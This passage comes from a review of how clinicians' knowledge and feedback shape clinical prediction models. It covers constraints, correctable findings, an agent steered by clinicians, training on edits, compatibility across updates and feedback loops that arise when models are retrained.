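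Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested such constraints at Stanford University. They used national records of 85,432 men diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 and 2005 who had surgery or radiotherapy. Their models used 23 features to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the men were. The team trained the models with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

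The researchers examined how a model treated tumour stage by setting every patient in the test data to the same stage, averaging the predicted survival and repeating this for each stage. They did the same for other features. In the model without constraints, predicted survival rose and fell erratically with tumour stage, PSA and one of the grades that describe how abnormal the cancer cells look. This happened even at values that many patients had, although the model was trained on data from 68,345 patients.

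The team then surveyed five clinicians about how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the features for which most of the five agreed on a direction, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. This left nine features, all of which should lower survival as they rise:

- age at diagnosis
- a score for other illnesses
- four measures of how far the cancer had spread
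- PSA
- two grades of cell abnormality

The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77 with or without these nine constraints. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team repeated the comparison with 18 training set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples at each size. The constraints improved the AUC with 100 or 200 patients but made no clear difference with more.

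The two kinds of model still gave individual patients different predictions, and the gap did not disappear as the training data grew. This is an example of model multiplicity, and it lets developers choose the version that clinicians can follow more easily. That choice has limits, because performance fell at every training-set size when the team forced all nine effects in the wrong direction. They reversed all nine together, so the test does not show whether one wrong rule among eight right ones would have lowered the AUC noticeably.

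A doctor who has the list of constraints knows that a higher PSA will never improve the predicted outcome if the other inputs stay the same, but she cannot tell from the list how much the prediction will change or for which patients it is likely to be wrong. Vallon and colleagues did not test whether the constraints helped clinicians predict the model's outputs.

A rule about the direction of risk, such as that risk must not fall as inflammation rises, can stay true even when a change in practice makes a predicted risk badly wrong. After clinicians in Southampton began using dexamethasone, high-risk patients still died about twice as often as low-risk patients, so this rule would probably have held.

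The rule would fail if doctors gave a very effective drug only to patients above some cut-off, because patients just above it might then do better than those just below. A constrained model could not learn this from new records, and would show a flat line where the true risk had dropped. Clinicians would see the shape they expected, so they would have little reason to object. Developers could guard against this by training an unconstrained version at each update and asking clinicians about any curve that differs between the two versions.

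In the prostate study, clinicians might well notice the change first. Specialists know about a new treatment as soon as they start to prescribe it, but its full effect cannot appear in ten-year survival data until ten years after patients receive it. Repeating a five-person survey at each update would be an easy way to find rules that have become doubtful.

### Correcting named findings

A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates named findings, then calculates the diagnosis from them. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, and researchers have since built versions for ultrasound scans of breast lumps and of children with suspected appendicitis.

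A user can see the estimated findings and overrule them. Suppose the software gives a 20% probability that a breast lump has an irregular margin and a 30% probability that the lump is cancer. The radiologist sees that the margin is irregular and changes 20% to 100%. If the second stage gives this finding a weight of 2, the log-odds of cancer rise by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and its probability rises from 30% to about 68%. (These figures are invented, and in some designs the effect also depends on the image.) *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes another kind of correction, in which the user alters the image, for example by enhancing faint dots on the skin until the software detects them.

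Either correction changes the output for one patient. The software will make the same mistake on the next similar scan unless developers collect the corrections and retrain it.

Correcting one of the software's mistakes can make its diagnosis worse if that mistake was cancelling out another. Developers have therefore tried to train models in which corrections do less harm. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can achieve this by responding less to every correction, and that a model that ignored the radiologist completely would have no harmful corrections.

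They tested this on three sets of breast ultrasound images, using findings that experienced readers had already labelled. One training method minimised the average error across the possible corrections, and the other minimised the worst error. The researchers compared the two from the same starting predictions, using seven combinations of training data and three test sets. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced the harm but reduced the benefit more, so the corrected predictions were worse overall. The disadvantage was larger on image sets the models had not trained on. Lai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the benefit of corrections disappeared when the data changed. A hospital with a new scanner therefore cannot assume corrections will work as well as before.

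Evidence on whether corrections help people is mixed, and most of it comes from outside medicine. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied 705 online participants who sorted emails or identified sparrows. In the email task, participants were right 76% of the time without software, 81% when they saw its answer, and 83% when they also saw its findings. Letting participants change the findings did not raise that average. When the software's answer was wrong, those who saw its findings were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Across both tasks, the researchers concluded that the design helped when the task seemed difficult, the findings were easy to recognise and participants actively used the controls.

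*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to measuring comprehension. Expert participants corrected the system less often as the study went on. The researchers took this as a sign that participants had learned how the system behaved, but could not entirely rule out that they had lost interest. A hospital that uses corrections as feedback would face the same ambiguity, because staff might make fewer corrections if the software improved, if they understood it better or if they were tired.

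The two stages can help people find the problem when practice changes. If radiologists still agree with the named findings but start to disagree with the diagnosis, the first stage still works and the link from findings to diagnosis has probably become outdated. With an ordinary image model, they would see only that the diagnoses had got worse. The design's weakness is its fixed list of findings. If a new scanning technique reveals a useful sign that is not on the list, radiologists have nowhere to enter it.

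### Steering an AI agent through several rounds

Clinicians can also help decide which findings belong on the list. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a procedure in which an AI agent searches doctors' notes for useful predictors while a team of clinicians and data scientists directs the search. The agent is a language model that follows written instructions and uses statistical tools. HACHI produces a short list of yes-or-no questions, each with a weight.

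The agent first extracts key phrases from each patient's notes and drafts a set of questions. It then looks for phrases that are linked to the outcome but missed by the current questions, and turns them into candidate questions. It answers each candidate for every patient from the notes. It tries the candidates in place of an existing question and keeps the best one if it improves the score. After ten passes, the team examines the questions, the answers for individual patients and the wrong predictions. The data scientists then turn the team's criticisms into new instructions, different data or changes to the code.

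In the first case study, the team wanted to predict which children with a head injury would receive a diagnosis of traumatic brain injury. They began with 400 children with the diagnosis and 400 without it, from two hospital sites in California, and limited the model to five questions.

| Round | AUC | What the team found | What they changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked whether the note mentioned a coma score; another asked about brain bleeds, which doctors usually know about only after a scan | Questions had to concern the patient; the team removed children with earlier scan results or an existing diagnosis |
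| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score seemed to raise the risk | The direction of each effect had to match the language model's medical expectation |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland site but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Both sites received equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay | The team stopped |

The first score was the highest because the model relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. As in the asthma example, acting on the clinicians' objection lowered measured performance but made the model more useful. An automatic search for the best AUC would have kept the brain-bleed question.

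In the second round, clinicians noticed that the coma score had the wrong direction, but the remedy relied on the language model to determine the right one. In the prostate study, by contrast, specialists chose the directions themselves. If medical knowledge changed after the language model's training, the agent might reject a new and correct pattern, and the team would have to look at the rejected questions to find out.

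The final model uses the answers to questions about loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal gait. Loss of consciousness has a weight of 1.58, which multiplies the odds of a brain injury by nearly five. A doctor could answer the questions at the bedside and see how each one affects the total. On the same notes, the standard PECARN rule for head injuries in children had an AUC of 0.75. PECARN's designers wanted above all to avoid missing injuries, so Feng and colleagues also compared the two at similarly high rates of detection. The new model correctly cleared 80.7% of uninjured children, compared with 55.6% for PECARN, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped.

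In the second case study, the model predicted kidney injury after general surgery, using data from 800 patients with the complication and 800 without. The first ten-question version had an AUC of 0.60, because the agent's instructions were to consider patients' characteristics and ignore the type of operation. After the team added surgical factors and asked for more specific questions, the AUC rose to 0.70. In the third round, the team required precise definitions with examples, such as an expected blood loss above 500 mL for major surgery, and the AUC rose to 0.73. An established kidney-risk score had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66.

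The team changed the procedure after seeing these results from each round, so they may somewhat overstate performance. Records of patients from later in 2024 provided a better check, and on these the three versions scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. Adding surgical factors clearly helped, but the last round did not improve the ranking further. All the evidence comes from past records at one academic medical centre.

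The teams spent about one or two hours per round reviewing and giving feedback. This is quick enough to repeat whenever practice changes, and the finished questions give clinicians something specific to check. For example, the kidney model treats minimally invasive surgery as protective. If surgeons began to use this type of surgery on much sicker patients, an anaesthetist reading the list of questions could point out that the weight given to it might no longer be right.

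Repeating the search could also make the model harder for clinicians to learn. Between the third and fourth rounds of the brain-injury study, four of the five questions changed, while the AUC rose by only 0.01. A doctor who had learned the earlier model would have had to learn a mostly new one. Feng and colleagues did not report how many individual predictions changed, or test whether clinicians outside the teams could predict the model's outputs. A future team could ask the agent to keep existing questions unless a replacement brought a worthwhile gain.

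### Asking clinicians which model they prefer

Developers of language models often ask people to choose between two outputs. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which estimates how much people would like a new output, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Most people can say which of two letters they prefer, but it is much harder to judge whether a 71% or a 74% chance of survival is the better prediction for a patient.

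Vallon and colleagues tested whether clinicians could make such choices if they also saw explanations of the models' predictions. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw two charts of SHAP values, one from a model with the nine constraints and one from a model without them. Each chart showed the five most important features and how far each one moved the prediction. The clinicians chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed. Beforehand, they watched a ten-minute training video and answered ten questions to check that they understood the task.

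The researchers made differences between the models easier to find. They used models trained on only 400 patients, a size at which the two kinds performed similarly but behaved differently. They chose nine pairs of models from the quarter of pairs with the largest average difference in SHAP values. They also chose half the patients from the cases with the largest differences.

Clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two sets of SHAP values were further apart. The coefficient was 0.2947 (*p* = 0.031), so each additional unit of distance multiplied the odds of that choice by about 1.34. Vallon and colleagues regard this as first evidence that clinicians can give the kind of feedback that preference training needs.

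Overall, however, clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), according to the appendix, which is no better than chance. They were also about equally confident whichever model they chose, with average ratings of 2.62 and 2.65 out of 5. The trend suggests that large differences affected their choices, but the experiment does not show that they could reliably recognise the model that followed the clinical rules.

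The SHAP charts may have been part of the difficulty, because each shows one patient at one value, while a constraint describes what happens when a feature changes. If a model wrongly predicts better survival for a later tumour stage, the chart for a man with an early tumour won't show the error. The curves the researchers had used to find the erratic patterns would have been more informative. Also, only one clinician reviewed each patient's case, so nobody knows how often two specialists would have made the same choice.

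The researchers tested whether clinicians could supply these preferences. They did not build a reward model or use the preferences to improve the risk model, leaving both to future work. The experiment therefore cannot show whether preference training makes a risk model more accurate, easier to understand or even more agreeable to clinicians.

Preferences would also be harder to revise than stated rules. If a new drug changed the importance of PSA, developers could find the PSA constraint and delete it. A set of 216 choices doesn't include the clinicians' reasons, so developers could not tell which choices depended on the old treatment. They would have to discard old choices by date or ask clinicians to choose again.

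### Training language models on clinicians' edits

Clinicians who use language models already produce feedback when they correct drafts of notes and messages. Developers can train the model to reproduce the corrected text, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*. In *direct preference optimisation*, they instead train it to make the preferred version of a text more likely and the rejected version less likely. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared these and other methods for drafting replies to patients' messages. They judged the drafts by how much editing a clinician would still need to do. This measures agreement with the clinician and work saved, but not whether the clinician can predict when a draft will be wrong.

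An edit often contains information the model never had. For example, a doctor may add a test result she has just heard by phone. If developers train the model on the corrected note, they teach it to write test results that do not appear in its source material.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial product that drafts notes from recorded consultations. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. They could not publish those notes, so they built a test from 5,821 public hospital records. Three language models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays, and a fourth model edited the drafts to resemble the summaries that clinicians had written.

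Training on all the edits made the new summaries more like the clinicians' own but less faithful to the records. For one of the models, a score for matching medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while its accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the improvement in matching and largely prevented the loss of faithfulness. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases they judged the original model more faithful than the model trained on all edits, and in nine they judged the model trained on the filtered edits at least as faithful as the original.

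These results show that agreement and accuracy can diverge, because the same training improved one and damaged the other. A doctor might find the filtered model easier to check, since more of its statements can be traced to the record, but Jeong and colleagues did not measure comprehensibility.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing a language model's draft. Much of their editing adapted general answers to their hospital's practices and their patients' expectations. A model trained on such edits might suit that hospital but mislead doctors at another. The researchers also saw signs of automation bias, so doctors may have left some sentences unedited without agreeing with them.

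Jeong and colleagues tried to separate personal preferences from edits that would improve the model for everyone. Their automatic sorting matched the experts' majority view in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts themselves often disagreed. When practice changes, a new treatment may at first appear in only a few doctors' edits. In the summer of 2020, a filter might have classed early mentions of dexamethasone as personal preference and removed them. Because the filter also protects the model from invented facts, it might have removed a doctor's reason for giving the drug if that reason wasn't in the patient's record. These removals could delay the model's adjustment to better care.

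A language model has no curve or list of questions where a reviewer could look up an outdated habit. Doctors would probably notice it first, as they made the same correction in note after note. Developers could watch for these repeated edits and ask a clinical panel whether practice had changed before filtering the edits out.

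## Retraining experiments on stored patient records

Developers can measure how much an update changes a model's answers before it affects any patient. They train one version on older records and another on newer ones, then run both on the same cases. The results provide some of the evidence missing from Hatherley's argument about update opacity.

### Replaying the years in order

In the usual design, researchers sort the records by date, train a model on the earliest period and test it on the next. They then add that next period to the training data, retrain the model and test it on the one after, repeating this through the remaining records. The order matters because a random split would let a model that is supposed to date from 2017 learn from patients treated in 2023.

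In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested retraining on records of 589,310 visits to an emergency department in Western Australia. They trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need admission, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model still ranked patients well, with an average AUC of 0.875, but its daily forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 beds. Retraining raised the AUC to about 0.89 and cut the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds. Retraining every three months was not clearly better than retraining every six, so this hospital could have given its staff half as many new versions to learn with no clear loss of accuracy.

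Researchers can compare the old and new versions' answers for the same patient, which a doctor on a ward can rarely do. But no doctors take part, so these experiments cannot show what doctors had learned about the old version or whether they would notice the changed answers.

### Counting the answers an update breaks

Compatibility is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues introduced the measure in 2019 in work on how people cope with updated software. If an old model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, for example, developers can compare the compatibility of two possible updates by counting how many of those 900 patients each one also gets right.

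| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Old errors corrected | 80 | 35 |
| Correct answers broken | 50 | 5 |
| Right in total | 930 | 930 |
| Compatibility | 850/900 = 0.944 | 895/900 = 0.994 |

Both updates are 93% accurate, but update A makes ten times as many errors in cases where doctors had reason to trust the model. Its compatibility score of 0.944 also looks better than it is, because the lowest possible score here is 0.922. If two versions are right about 900 and 930 of the same 1,000 patients, they must both be right about at least 830 of them, which is 92.2% of 900.

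The score doesn't measure how many errors an update fixes. A new version identical to the old one would score a perfect 1, so developers also need to count the fixes. The score also gives every new error the same weight, although five that all concern newborn babies may matter more than fifty scattered ones.

### When the output is a ranking

Many risk models give each patient a probability rather than an answer that is simply right or wrong. Staff may review the ten highest-risk patients on a quiet night but only the top four on a busy one. If developers choose a cut-off to compute compatibility, the result depends on their choice. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which two models both rank every patient perfectly, yet their compatibility is 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the new model's cut-off.

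Their alternative, published in August 2023, counts pairs of patients. Each pair contains one patient who had the outcome, such as death, and one who did not. A model ranks the pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk. Rank-based compatibility is the share of the old version's correctly ranked pairs that the new version also ranks correctly:

*C*ᴿ = Σ 1(*p*ᵒᵢ < *p*ᵒⱼ) · 1(*p*ᵘᵢ < *p*ᵘⱼ) / Σ 1(*p*ᵒᵢ < *p*ᵒⱼ)

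Here *i* stands for each patient without the outcome and *j* for each patient with it, while *p*ᵒ and *p*ᵘ are the risks from the original and updated versions. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In a small example with 30 pairs, the original version ranks 26 correctly. The updated version ranks 28 correctly, including 25 of those 26, so *C*ᴿ is 25/26, or 0.96.

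Ötles and colleagues also changed how the update learns. Training normally minimises a loss, *L*, which grows as the predicted probabilities move away from what happened to the patients. They added a penalty for broken pairs:

total loss = α*L* + (1 − α)(1 − *C̃*ᴿ)

Developers set α between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary training. *C̃*ᴿ is a smoothed version of *C*ᴿ. Training improves a model in tiny steps, but a plain count of pairs would not change until two patients swapped places. The smoothed version gives partial credit based on how far apart their risks are.

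The team tested this on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, with models that predicted death in hospital. They trained the old model on 1,000 patients and the updates on 5,000, then tested them on another 2,577. In each of 40 repetitions, they compared their method with the best of 150 ordinary updates. With equal weight on the two goals, *C*ᴿ rose from 0.947 to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The update therefore misranked 3.4% of the pairs that the old model had ranked correctly, instead of 5.3%. The AUC fell by 0.009, with an interval from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so the method may have reduced accuracy.

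Ötles and colleagues split the records at random rather than by date, so the new version had more data than the old one but did not reflect newer practice. Drift would probably lower compatibility, because the two versions would learn different relationships. They also did not test users, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows what value of *C*ᴿ is good enough.

### Patients who fall down the list

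The 2023 experiment kept the model's inputs the same, but hospitals often update a model by adding an input. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) found that rank-based compatibility gives little protection in that case. They used 78,475 emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Their update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had within three hours of arrival. For comparison, they retrained the model on its old inputs.

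The update was better overall. Its list of the 20% of patients at highest risk contained 38.4% of those later admitted, compared with 35.9% for ordinary retraining. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, the share on the list fell from 18.8% to 4.2%.

This happened mainly because the model had learned that untested patients tend to be less ill, which is true on average. Its predicted risks for these patients were closer to their real admission rate than before the update. The weights on the old inputs also changed. Age counted for less, probably because the laboratory results now carried some of the same information, and untested older patients had no results to make up for the difference. A doctor could see an 80-year-old man drop down the list although nothing in his record had changed.

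Adding the compatibility penalty brought the share of untested patients on the list back only to 11.3%. Another variant fixed the order of untested patients relative to each other, so the update broke none of those pairs. The list still included only 7.3% of them, because patients with test results had moved ahead of the whole group.

The team then reserved a share of places on the list for untested patients, equal to the share they had held after ordinary retraining. This brought the figure for untested patients back to 18.7%, while the list still caught 38.1% of all admitted patients. Results were almost the same at a second hospital, where the researchers had written down their predictions before training any model. A reserved share is also easy to explain to staff in one sentence. But it did not help everyone equally. At the first hospital, the list caught 11.7% of untested Black patients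 who were later admitted, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

### Flipped predictions and equally good models

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) followed a model through several retrainings in date order. They used four public datasets covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, who had worn glucose sensors for about 11,300 weeks in total. The model classified each week as high or low risk. A high-risk week had more than three episodes in which blood sugar stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

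The researchers split each dataset into six batches by date, put each person in only one batch, and compared four strategies. The table gives the AUC, the gap between groups in the share of high-risk weeks the model detected, and a measure of how arbitrary its predictions were (lower is better).

| Strategy | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by carers' education | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
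| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 points | 16 points | 25 points | 0.10–0.11 |
| Newest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 points | 17 points | 20 points | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 17 points | 13 points | 15 points | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 16 points | 12 points | 17 points | 0.07–0.08 |

Between one retraining and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk. A second measure was less reassuring. This was self-consistency, the chance that two models trained on different random samples of the same records give the same answer for an individual. A value of 1 means they always agree, 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 0.75 means that about one model in seven differs from the rest. On average, 31.9% of individuals fell below 0.75 at some stage. This average is uncertain because the underlying figures ranged from 0% to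 100%, and the paper's breakdown by subgroup gives averages of only 9% to 17%.

Bilionis and colleagues also compared models with nearly equal accuracy and found that any two typically disagreed on 20% to 32% of predictions. This is called model multiplicity, and it means that some changed answers have no clinical explanation. If one model rates a child's week high-risk and a similarly accurate model rates it low-risk, the answer depends partly on which model the developers happened to release. These models were weak, however, and a model that separates patients more clearly would probably leave fewer patients with conflicting predictions.

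Models trained only on the newest batch were no more accurate than a model that was never retrained. The small amount of data cannot fully explain this, because training on a random sample of about the same size from all past batches worked nearly as well as training on all the data. The variety of patients probably mattered more. A batch contained only about 17 to 30 children on average, and weeks of data from the same child tend to be similar, while the random sample included many more children. According to the paper's text, training on only the newest batch consistently widened gaps between groups, but in the paper's table this strategy had the smallest gaps by sex.

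Old records do not always help. Records of COVID-19 patients from before June 2020, for example, reflect a higher risk than patients faced once dexamethasone was in use. Williams and colleagues also warn that a sudden recent change can have too little influence on a model trained on all past data.

Finally, Bilionis and colleagues let the model abstain when a week's data looked unlike anything in its training data, and passed those cases to a clinician. This generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and stable, although some groups gained nothing. The abstentions could also help doctors know where the model is unreliable. But the model abstained often for 8.4% of children from lower-income homes and 5.3% of those from higher-income homes, so lower-income families would more often go without its help.

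### Whether the reasons change when the answers do not

Artelt and colleagues pointed out that two versions of a model can give the same answer for different reasons. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured this in chest X-rays. They trained three neural networks to recognise pneumonia, tuberculosis and other conditions, and compared each network at an early and a later stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. For each image, they took the heat maps from the two stages and divided the area that both highlighted by the area that either one highlighted. A value of 1 would mean the highlighted region had not moved.

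| Network | LayerCAM heat maps | Grad-CAM++ heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The highlighted regions moved in every network, even though the answers stayed correct. But which network was steadiest depended on which of the two explanation methods was used. A radiologist who sees the highlighted region move after an update therefore cannot tell from one method how much the network's reasoning has changed. Accuracy across all patients also rose in the later networks.

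Some apparent changes in models that use patient records come from the measurement itself. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) examined SHAP values for intensive-care patients. The variance of the values for age was about 14 times as high with a comparison group of 100 patients as with one of 1,000. Developers comparing two versions of a model should therefore use the same large comparison group for both.

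Other changes come from model multiplicity, in which different models perform almost equally well. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021) examined 350 nearly optimal models built from intensive-care data and found that the importance ranking of inputs across the whole set differed from the ranking in the best model. Creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, was among the top seven inputs in 19 models. If an update replaced one of these models with another, doctors could mistake the new ranking for a medical discovery, as with a refitted Southampton score.

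Correlated inputs make this worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes 50 successive retrainings on artificial data with strongly correlated inputs and a little more noise each time. The correlation between the first ranking of inputs and later ones fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50. By contrast, *CredWise* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between a credit-risk model's rankings in 2017 and 2018, although the inputs had drifted. That comparison covers only two years of loans, and a model that keeps the same rules should rank its inputs similarly.

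In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested whether explanations from an old version of a payment fraud detector still apply to its successor. He replaced the five inputs that each explanation ranked as most important with typical values and measured how much the new version's score changed. Old explanations identified inputs that mattered to the new version, but consistently less well than fresh ones did, and the gap did not grow over time. Doctors who rely on what they remember of an earlier version might also have a partly correct picture of the new one, which would make it harder to recognise that the picture is outdated.

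A model's reasons can thus change while its answers stay correct, but none of these experiments shows how often this happens when a hospital updates a clinical risk model. Williams and colleagues retrained their model over six years but reported its SHAP values only for the whole period combined. *Prediction of Early Hospital Admission (≤24 Hours) After Stroke* compares SHAP values for patients from 2019–2022 and 2023–2025, but only for a single model.

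A better test would compare each dated version with the next and check whether the change exceeds normal variation. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* offers a way to estimate that variation by resampling the training data many times and recording how much each input's rank moves. The same test could show whether fixing the direction of an effect, as in the Stanford prostate study, makes a model's explanations more stable.

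### Listing the groups that gained and lost

Developers can use a compatibility score to see how many correct answers became wrong after an update, but a doctor needs to know which ones. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, propose a report that lists groups of cases where an update made the model better or worse, with a plain description and the size of each change.

A program looks for clusters of similar cases on which the two versions perform differently, and suggests a description for each. A person then checks a small sample to see whether the description fits, and corrects it if necessary. After that, users can search the list for the kinds of cases they care about and add their own groups.

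The researchers applied this to updates of six commercial systems, three that label images and three that answer questions. They found 63 cases where an update made an image system significantly worse on a particular group. Google's system improved slightly overall, for example, but its accuracy fell by 17.7 percentage points in recognising people in black-and-white photographs and by more than 60 points on stop signs.

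Eyuboglu and colleagues did not test the method on clinical records. In a hospital, it could provide the warnings for an update card, such as the earlier example of missed fractures in children. Its main weakness is coverage, since the listed groups in the image systems accounted for only 5% to 17% of the variation in how the update affected individual cases. Rida and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to describe scattered changes with a short list of rules.

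Small groups also make the results unreliable. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits that compared an updated model with its frozen predecessor to see whether gaps between groups had changed. In one setting with 1,250 cases per reporting period, 95% intervals calculated by a standard method contained the true change only about 85% of the time. A hospital that checked dozens of patient groups this way could easily warn doctors about changes that had not happened or miss real ones.

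### Language models and revised guidelines

Hospitals that rent a language model may not know when its maker has updated it. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets out questions for scoring providers, including whether customers can keep an exact version and whether the list of changes describes the model's behaviour as well as new releases. Medical guidelines can change even if the model stays the same, and researchers have begun to test whether language models follow the revisions.

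In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions to guideline recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked for current advice. They used another language model to assess whether each response recognised the revision, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the change. For example, if a revised guideline recommends a drug only for patients with healthy kidneys, a response that recommends the drug but omits the kidney restriction has recognised the revision without fully incorporating it.

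| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (strongest tested) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses, a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases. They found that 144 responses did not fully incorporate the revised evidence, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. When the researchers instructed the model to prioritize the revised evidence, it repeated outdated advice in 4.3% of responses instead of 5.9%, but the share of responses that fully incorporated the evidence barely changed.

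These results suggest that doctors could easily trust a response too much because it mentions the new guideline. Even the strongest model left out part of the change in about a fifth of its responses, so doctors would also have to check the conditions, doses and patient groups. The task was also easier than it often is in practice, because the models were given the relevant evidence and did not have to find it. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, TempoMed, in which models gave inconsistent answers about guidelines from different years and searching for information did not reliably solve the problem.

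A model can also appear to follow a new guideline without having learned anything new. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examined 20 cases involving guidelines published after GPT-4o's release. The model sometimes followed them because they repeated recommendations from earlier editions. A test of updating therefore has to focus on recommendations that changed, as Zeng and colleagues did.

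The tests go out of date too. *AusClinBench* (2026) scores 28 language models against current Australian clinical policy. It first ran in July 2026, and by October its answer on acute rheumatic fever had to be corrected to match the current guideline. Until then, a model that gave the current advice could have lost marks for it. A hospital that reuses the same questions after every update would need clinicians to review the answer key each time.

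## Theory and simulation of models that learn from the practice they influence

Once doctors act on a model's alerts, patient records also contain the results of those alerts, but retraining experiments treat the records as a neutral account of what happens to patients. A new version trained on these records partly learns the effects of the old one, which creates a feedback loop. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described such loops as known from predictive policing but not yet observed in healthcare. Researchers have since studied them largely through mathematics and simulation, partly because it is impossible to observe the same hospital over the same year both with and without a model.

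Medicine can produce such loops without any software. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which then shapes whom they diagnose. If doctors seldom test young women for a heart condition, for example, the records will contain few young women with it, and the next study will make the condition look like a disease of older men. A model can speed up this loop because developers may retrain it every few months.

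### A treatment that erases its own warning

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a certain pattern of blood results, and 30% of them die without a particular treatment. A model trained on their records estimates each patient's risk of death at 30%. It issues an alert for any risk of 15% or more, and doctors respond with the treatment, which cuts mortality to 10%. At the end of each year, the developers retrain the model on that year's records.

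| Year | Risk the model gives | Alert | Deaths among 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | No | 300 |
| 2 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 3 | 10% | No | 300 |
| 4 | 30% | Yes | 100 |

The model learns from year 2 that these patients have a 10% risk, so it stops issuing alerts and 300 patients die in year 3. The example assumes that doctors give the treatment only after an alert and that the model has no input for treatment. Training on all past years would only delay the failure. The estimated risk would fall from 30% to 20%, 16.7%, 15% and then 14%, and the alerts would stop in year 6.

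The 10% figure is correct for patients who receive the treatment. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, extra care has hidden the danger, but here the model itself prompted that care. A doctor in year 3 sees a pattern she has learned is dangerous, but the model gives a low risk and the SHAP values show that the blood results add little to it. To understand this, she would have to know that "10%" now means the risk for patients treated as last year's alerts recommended. An experienced doctor might treat the patient anyway, but a new colleague would have less reason to doubt the score.

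### Why retraining introduces bias

Liley, Emerson and colleagues analysed the problem in general terms in *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* (2021). They define *naive updating* as replacing a score with one fitted to records that the old score influenced. They assume that the model uses data recorded before doctors see the score, that doctors then intervene partly because of the score, and that the outcome comes afterwards. Each new version replaces the old one and applies to new patients. In the basic case, nothing else changes between versions, so any bias comes from updating rather than drift.

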